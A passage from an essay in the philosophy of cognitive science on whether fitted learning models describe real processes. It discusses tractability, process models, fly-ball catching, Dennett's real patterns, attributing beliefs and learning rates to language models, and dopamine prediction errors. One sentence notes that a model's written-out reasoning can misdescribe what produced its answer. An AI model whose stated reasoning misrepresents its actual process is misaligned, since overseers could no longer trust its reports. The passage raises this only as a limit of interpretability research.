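Van Rooij and colleagues reply that this defence depends on what "as if" means. They find five possible meanings in the writings of rational analysts and argue that none of them removes the problem.

Nobody knows of a physical system, quantum computers included, that could solve NP-hard problems efficiently. This counts against the idea that people produce the optimal behaviour without computing anything, as a bird's wing produces lift. Some scientists have claimed that nature does solve such problems, for example that soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of points, but these claims have not held up. Chater and Oaksford probably don't think people do without computation anyway, since they write that people "have to use successful algorithms".

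NP-hardness is a property of the function, so it limits every algorithm for computing that function. The limit applies even if the computation is unconscious, as is plausible, and networks of neurons carry it out in a way that looks nothing like a logician's calculations. Psychologists who simulate such processes often find that they run quickly, but Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the processes can run quickly only for some inputs.

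Another possibility is that evolution or learning solved the problem in advance. If evolution only settled which function is best for us, we still have to compute that function in each new situation. Storing all the answers would remove the problem, since we could look them up, but people understand sentences that nobody has uttered before, and evolution can't have stored an answer for each of them. Chater and Oaksford accept that flexible behaviour may require some computation on the spot.

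"As if" could also mean that people use heuristics, shortcuts that often but not always give the optimal answer. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the theory of what people compute would then contradict the theory of how they compute it. A tractable heuristic must differ from an intractable function on infinitely many inputs, where the two theories predict different behaviour. So if people use the heuristic, the optimal function is the wrong description of what they compute. Van Rooij and colleagues still accept the optimal function as a working hypothesis until researchers discover what people really compute.

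Finally, people might approximate the optimal answer, with some guarantee that they won't be far off. But for many of the probabilistic models that rational analysts use, approximation is NP-hard too, although many researchers assume it is easy even where exact calculation is not. For example, it is NP-hard to find an explanation that is nearly the most probable. There are exceptions, but van Rooij and colleagues think that anyone who appeals to approximation should show that their own function is one of them.

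They propose narrowing the claim. Birds fly well in ordinary weather and badly in violent storms, so an account of how they fly should specify the conditions. Similarly, a function that is intractable in general may be tractable for the inputs people normally meet. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^k × n steps, where n is the number of observations and k is the number of possible causes. With 1,000 observations and five causes, it takes 32,000 steps. With 50 causes, it takes about a billion billion. If everyday problems involve few causes, people can compute the optimal answers to them, and on those problems they behave as if they could compute the optimal answer to every problem.

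Chater and Oaksford could accept much of this, since they claimed only that behaviour approximately matches the optimum. But researchers who make this narrower claim must work out beforehand where behaviour should stop matching the optimum, and Friedman could not do that for his leaves.

The learning model updates a value with only a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, so the tractability argument does not count against it. A participant could easily compute a prediction error, but this does not show that any participant does.

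Fleig-Goldstein reports that many modellers have since retreated from claims of optimality. Some now use the same mathematics only to describe behaviour. Others assume that the mind makes nearly the best use of limited resources, an approach known as bounded rational analysis. When behaviour departs from the predicted optimum, they look for a limit that would explain the gap, such as the effort that computation takes. They add it to the model and look for the next gap. An optimal model used this way can help researchers discover what is inside the system. But they have to be right about the person's goals and environment, because a mistake about either would also produce a gap.

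### The demand for process

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, object to as-if models even when the calculations are feasible. Behavioural economics promised to make economic theory more realistic, but they argue that it mostly added parameters with psychological names to the old equations. In prospect theory, for example, a person choosing between gambles adjusts every probability and every payoff, multiplies each pair, adds up the results and picks the gamble with the highest total. Berg and Gigerenzer see little evidence that people do this.

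They also find some of the explanations nearly circular. In one influential model, people care about being ahead of or behind others, and a parameter measures how much. When participants share money, the fitted parameter is above zero, and economists then attribute the sharing to "social preferences". Modelers can make the same mistake with a learning rate. If someone abandons a slot machine after a single loss, their fitted learning rate, alpha, may be high. Saying that they switched because their learning rate was high explains nothing unless there is other evidence for the high rate.

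Critics also complain that economists confuse fitting with predicting. A later version of prospect theory matched the majority's choice in 99 of 100 pairs of gambles when its parameters were set to fit the data, but in only 75 when they came from an earlier study. A rival called the priority heuristic matched 85 with no adjustable parameters. For gambles that can only win money, it first compares the worst outcomes, and stops there if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise it compares the chances of the worst outcomes and then, if needed, the best outcomes.

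Because the heuristic sometimes stops early, it also predicts that some choices should be faster than others. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, report that the heuristic predicted people's choices, but studies of how people search for information did not support its predictions about the process. On that evidence, a leading alternative to as-if models is only an as-if model. Moscati, in *Behavioral and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that behavioral and heuristic models are generally as-if models because their proposed mechanisms are too demanding for people to carry out, even unconsciously, though he doesn't consider this a defect.

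Researchers do not agree on what a process model is. Jarecki and colleagues asked 62 of them to classify 116 models, and found agreement of only 0.27 on a scale where 0.60 counts as good. They therefore proposed that a process model must have at least one intermediate stage between input and output, specify what that stage represents, and make a prediction about it that researchers can test separately from the final choice. The stage should also fit what is known about mental capacities, although researchers can propose new kinds of process if they explain their reasoning.

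Prospect theory fails this test because it does not specify whether the mind adjusts payoffs or probabilities first, or adjusts both at once. The priority heuristic passes even if it is false, since a process model does not have to be true. A weighted sum usually fails because researchers infer its weights from the judgments it is supposed to explain. If a model's only intermediate stages are free parameters of this kind, Jarecki and colleagues call it a measurement model.

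Whether the learning model counts as a process model depends on what a researcher claims for it. In the model, value and prediction error come between the reward and the next choice. A researcher has a process model if they identify value with a measurable internal state and predict how that state will change after each reward, but not if they use the equations only to forecast choices. Alpha complicates this because it is estimated from the choices and affects every predicted value. One solution could be to estimate alpha from the first half of a session and use it to predict the internal states in the second half. Even then, the data might not single out one model, since different process models of perceptual choice can predict the same choices and response times.

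### Catching a fly ball

Two accounts of how a baseball outfielder catches a high ball predict different movements. Wilson and Golonka (2013) describe the traditional account in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*. On this account, the fielder perceives the ball's initial speed and direction, simulates the rest of its flight, runs to where it will land and waits. An as-if theorist could use the same physics without claiming that fielders perform the simulation.

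The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that a fielder can manage without knowing the landing point. Take the ball's height above the fielder's eyes and divide it by its horizontal distance from the fielder. The result is the tangent of the angle at which the fielder has to look up. Suppose the ball starts at eye level, travels horizontally at 15 metres per second and lands 60 metres away after four seconds. Ignoring air resistance and rounding gravity to 10, its height after t seconds is 5t(4 − t) metres. Its distance from someone standing at the landing point is 15(4 − t) metres. The (4 − t) cancels, leaving t/3, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. For someone standing elsewhere, it doesn't:

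| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 metres too far forward | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* uses catching a fly ball as an example of a control law. The fielder backs up if the ball's rise in their view speeds up, because the ball will go over their head, and runs in if the rise slows down, because the ball will land in front of them. Keeping the rise steady brings the fielder to the ball. Researchers call this optical acceleration cancellation. The gaze heuristic that Berg and Gigerenzer describe is slightly different. The fielder waits until the ball is high and then runs so that the angle of gaze stays nearly constant, whereas in Chapman's version of optical acceleration cancellation the angle keeps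 growing. Neither rule requires the fielder to work out where the ball will land.

A fielder who has calculated the landing point should run straight to it and be able to point to it, while one who follows the angle should keep adjusting their speed and arrive at about the same time as the ball. According to Berg and Gigerenzer, players often back up before running in, and even experts find it very hard to point to where a ball will land. The two accounts also suggest different ways to help a fielder. A screen showing the ball's initial speed and the wind would help with calculating where it will land, but not with keeping an angle steady.

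On ordinary balls, however, the running paths can look much the same. William Warren and his colleagues therefore tested the theories in virtual reality (Brown University, 2010). Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010) reports that eight baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and ran freely around a forty-by-forty-foot room. The researchers made some balls follow physically impossible paths. The players adjusted their forward and backward running to the ball's angle of elevation. They also moved sideways to keep it at a constant bearing, according to Science 2.0's *How do outfielders catch fly balls*. This behavior fitted Chapman's strategy better than it fitted prediction or a third theory, in which fielders keep the ball's image moving in a straight line.

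The result is strong evidence against a fielder who calculates once and then stops watching, but weaker evidence against one who keeps updating the prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model of the second kind, which combines what the fielder sees with the ball's size and the strength of gravity. They tested it by making virtual gravity 10% stronger or weaker than on Earth. Chapman's rule works under any constant gravity, because the tangent still rises steadily at the landing point, but a fielder who assumes normal gravity will misjudge how long the ball stays up and therefore where it lands.

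The participants' paths, movements and timing fitted the predictive model well. That reopens the question, but the task may have encouraged prediction, and it was less like fielding than what Warren's athletes did. The ball always landed only three metres from the starting position, and it vanished for the last tenth of its flight, when participants had to press a button to estimate its arrival.

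Fielders may also use different methods for different parts of the task. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* mentions researchers who think that fielders like Mays predict where the ball will land, because controlling a run by sight would require a constant view of the ball. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can reach a ball. A fielder could therefore use one process to decide whether to run and another to get there.

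## The intentional stance and its use on language models

Anyone watching an outfielder run back can predict that she will keep going until she reaches the ball, because she wants to catch it and thinks it will land behind her. The prediction is equally good whether she is simulating the ball's flight or holding her angle of gaze steady. Dennett based his philosophy of mind on such predictions. He argued that if we can predict someone's behaviour well enough by attributing beliefs and desires to them, those attributions describe something real, even if we haven't found the beliefs in their brain. Other philosophers have since extended the argument to language models. The argument also gives researchers a reason to think that a learning rate fitted to a participant's behaviour is more than a convenient summary, even if they know nothing about the participant's internal workings.

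### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means calculating its behavior from its physical state and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming it will do what it is designed to do, as people do when trusting an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly.

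He illustrates all three stances with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off, each with eight neighbours. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, and in every other case it will be off. Someone who takes the physical stance applies this rule to each cell and can predict the grid's whole future without error.

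A glider is a group of five cells whose shape reappears every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, because the cells stay in place and only switch on and off. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where one will be after 400 ticks without working out the steps in between, provided no debris gets in its way. Streams of gliders can also serve as parts of a computer. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about ten trillion cells. If the computer ran a chess program playing White, one could predict its next move by looking for White's best move, without considering cells or gliders.

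The higher stances make prediction easier but less reliable. A prediction can fail because the program plays badly or because stray debris breaks the computer in the middle of a game. Dennett notes that even in ordinary chess, the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. He accepts that the physical stance gives the better prediction whenever the stances disagree, but making that prediction may take more calculation than anyone can do.

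A researcher could take any of these stances towards a language model in the planet game. The researcher could, in principle, predict the model's next choice from the electrical state of the chips. The researcher could instead start from the fact that engineers trained the model to continue text, and ask which letter is most likely to follow the prompt. Or the researcher could reason that the model wants coins and has seen Planet X pay more often, so it will choose X.

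A fitted learning model is close to the intentional stance, since a value resembles a belief about how much reward a planet gives, and the softmax rule makes the planet with the higher value more likely to be chosen. But the model does not assume ideal rationality. When the odds never change, an ideal learner gives each new result less weight than the one before, because it has already seen more evidence. A participant with a fixed alpha of 0.3 still gives the latest result a weight of 0.3 after a hundred visits. So the parameters describe how a participant pursues reward, including how far the participant falls short of ideal learning.

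### What makes a pattern real

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a point rather than a physical part, but its position determines whether the chair will tip over. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless for prediction. A fitted learning rate could be like either point, since the fitting software returns a number whatever the participant does.

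Dennett counts a pattern as real if it makes the data shorter to describe. For the 900-dot frame of dark bars, how much shorter depends on the noise. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient code can transmit the exceptions in about 73 bits. With 10% wrong it takes about 420 bits, and with 25% about 730. With 50% wrong it takes all 900 bits, so the bars no longer shorten the description.

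People can make money by betting on a pattern even when it is noisy. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot by assuming plain bars and allowing for a fixed share of errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work much harder. Both get rich, whereas Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

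Dennett holds that patterns can be real, which separates him from a plain instrumentalist, for whom a model is only a tool. In his view, astrologers are wrong because the patterns they describe aren't there. Unlike a tool, which has to be made before anyone can use it, a pattern can also be in the data before anyone has described it.

Dennett also argues that a pattern in behaviour need not come from a matching structure inside. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains corresponding structures, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett answers with two programs that print bars. One prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, and adds noise. The other scatters black dots most thickly around five positions, producing smudges. It then repeatedly picks a vertical strip of three dots at random and recolours them to match the majority.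 The smudges gradually sharpen into bars, although the program contains no instruction to draw any.

A careful observer could tell the two programs' results apart, because the second program puts more of the edges a dot too far to the left or right. Dennett thinks it can still be reasonable to describe both results as bars. A computational realist wants to know which program was running. A transformer that rereads its list of visits instead of keeping a running value would be like the second program.

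Dennett thinks such patterns can be causes. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The beliefs that passers-by form predict the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does. He counts this as discovering a cause because one can change what the sign means to people and see whether the crowd changes. A pattern realist can test a learning rate in a similar way. If an experimenter swaps the payouts of the two machines, an alpha of 0.3 predicts how quickly the participant's choices will follow. But the experimenter changes only the rewards, not anything inside the participant.

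Dennett declined to say whether his view was instrumentalist or realist, because he thought it was clearer than either label.

### Counting the bits in a fitted model

Suppose a participant makes 200 choices between two machines. A plain list of them takes 200 bits. A researcher fits the learning model and gets an average negative log likelihood of 0.45 nats per choice. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so encoding the choices with the model takes 0.65 bits per choice, or about 130 bits for the whole record.

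Anyone decoding the record also needs alpha and beta. Stating them to ten decimal places would be pointless, because 200 choices determine a parameter only to about one part in 14, the square root of 200. Picking one of 14 possibilities takes about 3.8 bits, so the two parameters take about 8 bits. The total is 138 bits, 62 fewer than the original 200.

This calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the equations. A short computer program for them might take a few hundred bits, which is more than the model saves on one participant. With 50 similar participants, the saving grows to about 3,100 bits, while the sender transmits the program only once. So whether the pattern counts as real can depend on how much data there is and what the receiver already knows. Martínez and a co-author base a later criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest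 program that can produce the data given some other information.

The 62 bits are good evidence that the choices weren't coin tosses, but they may not be evidence of learning. If the participant chose machine A 170 times, the description "A, 85% of the time" needs only about 126 bits, including its single parameter, which is 12 fewer than the learning model needs. A similarly short description would work if she chose both machines equally often but repeated her previous choice 85% of the time. If neither habit compresses the record much, the 62 bits do favor learning, at least over those two habits.

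Even then, the saving comes from the whole model rather than from alpha alone. To see what alpha contributes, the researcher could refit the model with alpha fixed at 1, so that only the latest result from each machine counts. If the total barely rises, the record provides little evidence about how fast older results lose their influence.

Dennett's talk of getting rich corresponds closely to this arithmetic. Suppose Jones can bet on each choice at even odds, and each time divides all his money between the two machines in proportion to the model's probabilities. Every bit that the model saves doubles his money. But Jones needs alpha and beta before the session starts, so he must estimate them from an earlier session. If those estimates fit only the earlier session, he may lose money. Compressing the same record that the model was fitted to is a much easier test.

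A saving in bits, however large, cannot show that the participant computes a prediction error, because the saving could be 138 bits both for a player who keeps running values in her head and for one who rereads her notebook.

### Rival patterns

Two descriptions can also compress a record equally well and still disagree. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones predict what Ella will do using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Brown expects her to order the steak and Jones the lobster. Over the years each is sometimes right when they disagree, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would improve his account. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such cases to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because Brown and Jones predict different orders. In his view the patterns they describe are both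 real, no deeper fact makes one of them right, and the choice between them is practical.

The same thing could happen with our 200 choices. A second model might have no values, only a probability of staying after a win and another of switching after a loss, and it too might need 138 bits. Someone could object that if both patterns are real, too little is required for a pattern to count as real. A pattern realist can reply that one pattern doesn't exclude another, just as a poem can both rhyme and be in French. This fairly defends the claim that the record contains a learning-rate pattern. But researchers who report a learning rate usually mean that the participant learns in this way rather than some other way, and a tie between the two models doesn't support that.

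### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every conversation of a certain length in which one side's replies are sensible. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought that however well the machine talked, it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and he concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

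For a short bandit game, such a table would fit on a laptop. Each trial has four possible outcomes, because the participant plays one of two machines, A or B, and either wins or doesn't. A game of ten trials needs 349,525 entries, one for every history that could come before a choice. Suppose a programmer fills each entry with the probability that a learner with an alpha of 0.3 would choose A, and the computer chooses A with that probability. After enough games, the fitting software will estimate an alpha of 0.3, even though the computer never stores an estimate of either machine's value or subtracts one from a reward.

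I think a pattern realist has to accept that the ten-trial table has a learning rate of 0.3, in the only sense in which they think anyone has one. Two numbers and two equations summarise all 349,525 of its entries, so the pattern is there. A common reply is that large tables are impossible, since a 200-trial table would need about 10^120 entries and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Another reply is that the learning rule did operate at some point, in the programmer's computer, when the entries were worked out. Neither reply helps with the ten-trial table, which anyone could build. Block's machine is a counterexample only if one infers the computation from the pattern.

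Critics of language models raise a more realistic version of this worry when they suggest that the models have memorised their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this can be tested with problems a model has never seen. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on a kind of addition where numbers wrap around, as on a clock. At first the network got the training problems right and new ones mostly wrong, as one would expect from memorisation, but after much more training it solved both. A language model playing 100 rounds of the planet game is also almost certain to meet a history that nobody has written down before, which rules out a complete table of answers but not a collection of crude shortcuts.

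### As-if intentionality

John Searle objected to treating useful descriptions of this kind as literally true. A lawn that we call thirsty only behaves as if it were thirsty. Real thirst is about water, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Searle held that the lawn has only as-if intentionality. If that counted as real intentionality, he argued, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. As Shevlin (2026) notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Searle also made consciousness a condition of genuine intentionality and would therefore deny that language models have mentality.

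Defenders of Dennett can answer the part about water, because the intentional stance adds nothing to the physical one there. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) makes this point with the film *Cast Away*, in which the stranded Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson. The ball moves only when something pushes it. If Chuck's brother joined him and each separately tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from its supposed beliefs, they would have no reason to agree. Two users of a chatbot, however, can make the same guess about whether it will refuse a request, and then see whether they were right.

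This does not answer Searle's point about consciousness, since a system could be highly predictable and experience nothing. But his point matters less for learning rates than for beliefs. Someone who agrees with Searle could still accept that a language model has a learning rate, as long as "expected reward" means a quantity and not a feeling of anticipation.

### Belief as a surface property

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that how a mind works deep down is irrelevant to what it believes. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, to think less of a friend who buys a pair, and so on. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever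 was in their head.

On a purely behavioural version of this view, a block of balsa wood that always acted like a person with a given belief would have that belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that such a block is physically possible. He also prefers a version that includes conscious experience, under which the block could be at most a borderline believer. For AI systems he proposes a separate term, "belief*", which requires the behaviour but not the experience. A language model would believe* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently said so when asked and often relied on that fact when answering related questions.

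Schwitzgebel's main practical argument concerns two friends, Trina and Jordan, whose dispositions match but whose minds have different architectures. If we said that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and that word would be more useful than the other two for most purposes. He thinks that "believe" is already that word, or should be.

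A learning rate could be a trait of this sort. Some people change their minds after one bad result and others need ten, and we can describe this difference without knowing what causes it. On a superficialist account, the player with the notebook has the same learning rate as the player without one, provided that they behave alike in a wide range of situations. They don't, because their behavior would differ if the notebook were taken away.

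But Schwitzgebel's argument depends on why we want the concept. We care what our friends believe because we want to know what they will do and feel. A shop that wants to forecast its customers' purchases may care about learning rates for the same reason. A neuroscientist looking for cells that signal prediction errors needs to know what produces the disposition, so the difference between the two players matters more than their similarity. The same is true for an engineer who wants to change how a language model responds to feedback.

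### Mental states in language models

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) define "inflationism" as the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are right, and "deflationism" as the view that none are. Their starting point is that if we had written to a pen-pal for years and found them coherent and engaged, we would assume they had a mind without ever seeing them. They think a chatbot deserves the same assumption until someone finds a reason to withdraw it.

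One possible reason to deny that a chatbot has mental states is that its abilities don't generalise. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect memorisation or cheating. Another is that the chatbot's training explains its answers without appeal to mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues don't think either argument is decisive. A model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens instead of ten letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make systematic mistakes about probability too, and nobody concludes that they can't think about it at all. Grzankowski and colleagues arrive at a modest inflationism, on which we can provisionally attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to models but should be more cautious about consciousness.

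Attributing a learning rate requires even less than attributing a belief, so a modest inflationist could attribute one to a chatbot because a model fits well, and withdraw the attribution if the fitted value didn't generalise. The strawberry defence would not save the attribution in that case, because it distinguishes what a system can do from how it performs on a particular occasion, and a fitted learning rate measures performance. If the fitted rate is 0.3 with planets and 0.8 with slot machines, no hidden ability could make 0.3 correct for both.

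Goldstein and Levinstein ask for more than impressive behaviour. They consider whether language models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They draw conditions for representation from several theories. For instance, the states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and have a structure that mirrors that of the things they represent. They conclude that language models meet these conditions. They leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act, partly because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute a unified goal to it.

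In the planet game, their conditions on representation come close to a computational realist's prediction that an internal state tracks how rewarding Planet X has been and affects the choices. Without such a state, the fit would show only a disposition, and perhaps an unstable one.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to build systems that would show an AI's propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or giving a 65% probability to something that could be true or false. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's attitudes from behaviour alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger, whom he called Karl. For an AI system, Chalmers would start from the computational facts, including the network's weights and internal activity, and relevant facts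 about its environment. The goal is a "thought log" that lists the system's attitudes as they change.

Chalmers avoids some of Searle's worries by allowing generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. He admits that no current method comes close to a full log of a model's attitudes. Some methods find only what researchers already know to look for, and the reasoning that a model writes out can misdescribe what produced its answer.

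A learning rate isn't an attitude, so it would not have its own entry in the log. But a log of the planet game might record the model's probability that X will pay as 0.5 before a win, 0.65 after it, and 0.455 after a loss on the next trial. Each change is three tenths of the prediction error, so a researcher could calculate the learning rate from the log without fitting anything to the choices. If it matched the fitted learning rate, that would be far better evidence for computational realism than the fit alone.

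### Whose learning rate is it?

When a language model plays a space explorer, a learning rate could belong to the model, to the explorer or to one particular prompt. None of these philosophers discusses the question, but their views suggest different answers. For Chalmers and for Goldstein and Levinstein, it would belong to the model if the model had the right internal states. Grzankowski and colleagues write mainly about dialogue agents such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they would probably attribute it to the agent.

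Keeling and Street would attribute it to the character. They argue that characters exist in the conversation, not inside the model, and may be real patterns with beliefs of their own. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had objected that a chatbot companion is an illusion, since computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each process one step of the same conversation. Keeling and Street reply that different computers can produce the same character if its later states depend on its earlier ones in the right way, which the shared record of the conversation makes possible. For example, a character told off for being condescending may apologise more readily later, whichever computer produces the apology.

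Keeling and Street don't accept every character as a mind. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. One could predict the game by assuming four minds, but the two players' minds are enough, and they also explain what happens when someone steps out of character. Keeling and Street think language models are different because there is no player behind the character. As early evidence, they cite a finding that models respond outside a dialogue in ways that make little psychological sense. Their case for realism depends on Dennett's account of mental states, which they don't argue is correct.

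This reasoning suggests a way to decide whether a fitted learning rate, alpha, describes a model, the character it plays, or only its response to a particular prompt. Suppose researchers test three models, each playing the same four characters, with five wordings of the instructions. That makes 60 sessions. With 200 choices in each, 60 separate alphas would take about 230 bits to encode, compared with about 18 bits for one alpha per model and 23 for one per character. If one alpha per model predicts the choices almost as well as 60 separate alphas, the learning rate belongs to the model, and if one per character does, it belongs to the character. If alpha changes with the wording for the same model and character, it describes only the model's response to a particular prompt. This last possibility is serious, because fitted parameters can shift with the prompt.

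Goldstein and Levinstein mention that one could accommodate such instability by treating each session as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Each session could then have its own learning rate. But a rate that holds only for one session can't help anyone predict the next, and most people who report a learning rate for a language model want to use it to predict later sessions.

Daniel Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers should study behaviour in many contexts before they look for mental states inside a model. One common internal method trains a small program, called a probe, to tell from a network's activity whether a sentence is true. A successful probe may not reveal what the network believes, because it might be picking up what most experts think, or what the network merely accepts for the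 task at hand, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence without believing it. People's beliefs respond to evidence, while what they accept also depends on the practical stakes, so researchers can separate the two by varying the evidence and the stakes and watching what changes.

They treat a conversation as a language model's environment and suggest varying the model's training or standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. On this approach, a learning rate from one version of the planet game describes the model only in that setting unless it persists across these changes. The approach would also protect researchers from misreading a probe. A probe that seems to find the value of Planet X might have found the number of times X appears in the prompt, and varying the two separately would show whether the model's choices depend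 on either.

Behavioural evidence has limits too, even when it comes from varied settings. Taking away the notebook distinguishes our two human players, but deleting early visits from the prompt would not distinguish a language model that looks back over the list from one that updates a value as it reads, because both would have only the shortened list to work from. Shuffling the visits while keeping each visit's number might reveal more. A model that updated a value line by line would tend to treat the last line as the latest result, while one that looked back could go by the numbers. This would still be only a hint, because a model that looked back might also go by the order of the lines.

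## The realist reading and its test case in the brain

Neuroscientists can record an animal's neurons while it learns, and can change the neurons' activity to see whether the animal then learns something different, so its choices are not their only evidence of how it learns. If learning models describe the inner workings of anything, the evidence should be clearest in the brain.

### What a realist reading requires

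Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts.

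On the realist reading, something in the brain has to play the role of the learning model's value, Q, and something else the role of its prediction error. A larger reward has to increase the error signal, a higher value has to reduce it, and the error signal has to change the value. Two brain signals that rose and fell exactly like Q and the prediction error would not be enough if neither affected the other. Glimcher's "because" models, which explain a choice by the firing of neurons that encode value, involve the same kind of commitment.

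Other philosophers think a model can explain without such a mapping. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends a distinct kind of computational explanation in neuroscience. A standard example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response equals its own input divided by a total that includes its neighbours' inputs. If a whole scene becomes twice as bright, both the input and the total grow, so the response changes much less than the brightness does. Neuroscientists have found this pattern in several senses and species, probably produced by different mechanisms. Chirimuuta argues that, whatever the mechanism, we can explain why neurons respond this way by showing that it makes good use of their limited range. Frances Egan similarly argues that identifying the mathematical function a system computes can explain what it can do. For example, if we know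 that Marr's cash register computes addition, we can explain why the order of the groceries doesn't affect the total without knowing how the machine works inside.

This dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Chirimuuta and Egan could be right, and the learning rule could explain why people favour options that have recently given high rewards, even if no one's brain contains a prediction error. But a computational realist claims that the brain does contain one, and so needs evidence that the model maps onto the brain, whichever side is right about explanation.

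### Dopamine neurons

The strongest evidence comes from midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the classic account in 1997. As *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes it, most of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques (55 to 80%) fired more when a reward was unexpected, didn't change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. They also responded to cues that predicted a reward.

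The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't predict the response to the cue, because it makes only one correction per trial, after the outcome. Schultz, Dayan and Montague therefore used temporal difference learning, an extension that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s. It makes a new prediction at every moment. Leaving out the discount for delayed rewards,

prediction error = reward now + value now − value a moment ago

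where value means the reward still to come. Suppose a monkey has learned that a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. Until the light appears, the monkey expects nothing. When it appears, the value jumps from 0 to 1, so the prediction error is 1 although there is no juice yet. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1, or zero. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1. The neurons' burst, steady firing and pause match these three numbers.

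This is one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites two dozen papers supporting it from research on monkeys alone. But even a perfect match would show only that the neurons' activity resembles a prediction error, and less interesting signals also resemble one.

### Testing for any prediction error at all

Researchers usually look for prediction errors in the human brain by searching scans for activity that correlates with the errors computed from a fitted learning model. But these errors depend partly on the reward, so activity that varies only with the reward will also correlate with them. The result also depends on which model and learning rate the researchers chose.

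Caplin and Dean, who used the clicking experiment to study search, took an economist's approach to this problem. They asked what must be true of a signal if it is a prediction error, however the brain measures reward or forms expectations. They arrived at three conditions. If winning produces more activity than losing in one gamble, it must do so in every gamble with the same prizes. If one gamble produces more activity than another after a win, it must also do so after a loss. Outcomes that were certain in advance must all produce the same activity.

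The following numbers show how three signals would respond to gambles with a 25% or 75% chance of winning, and to outcomes known in advance. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Signal | 25% gamble: win / loss | 75% gamble: win / loss | Certain: win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.25 / −0.75 | 0 / 0 |
| Reward alone | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Surprise | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0 / 0 |

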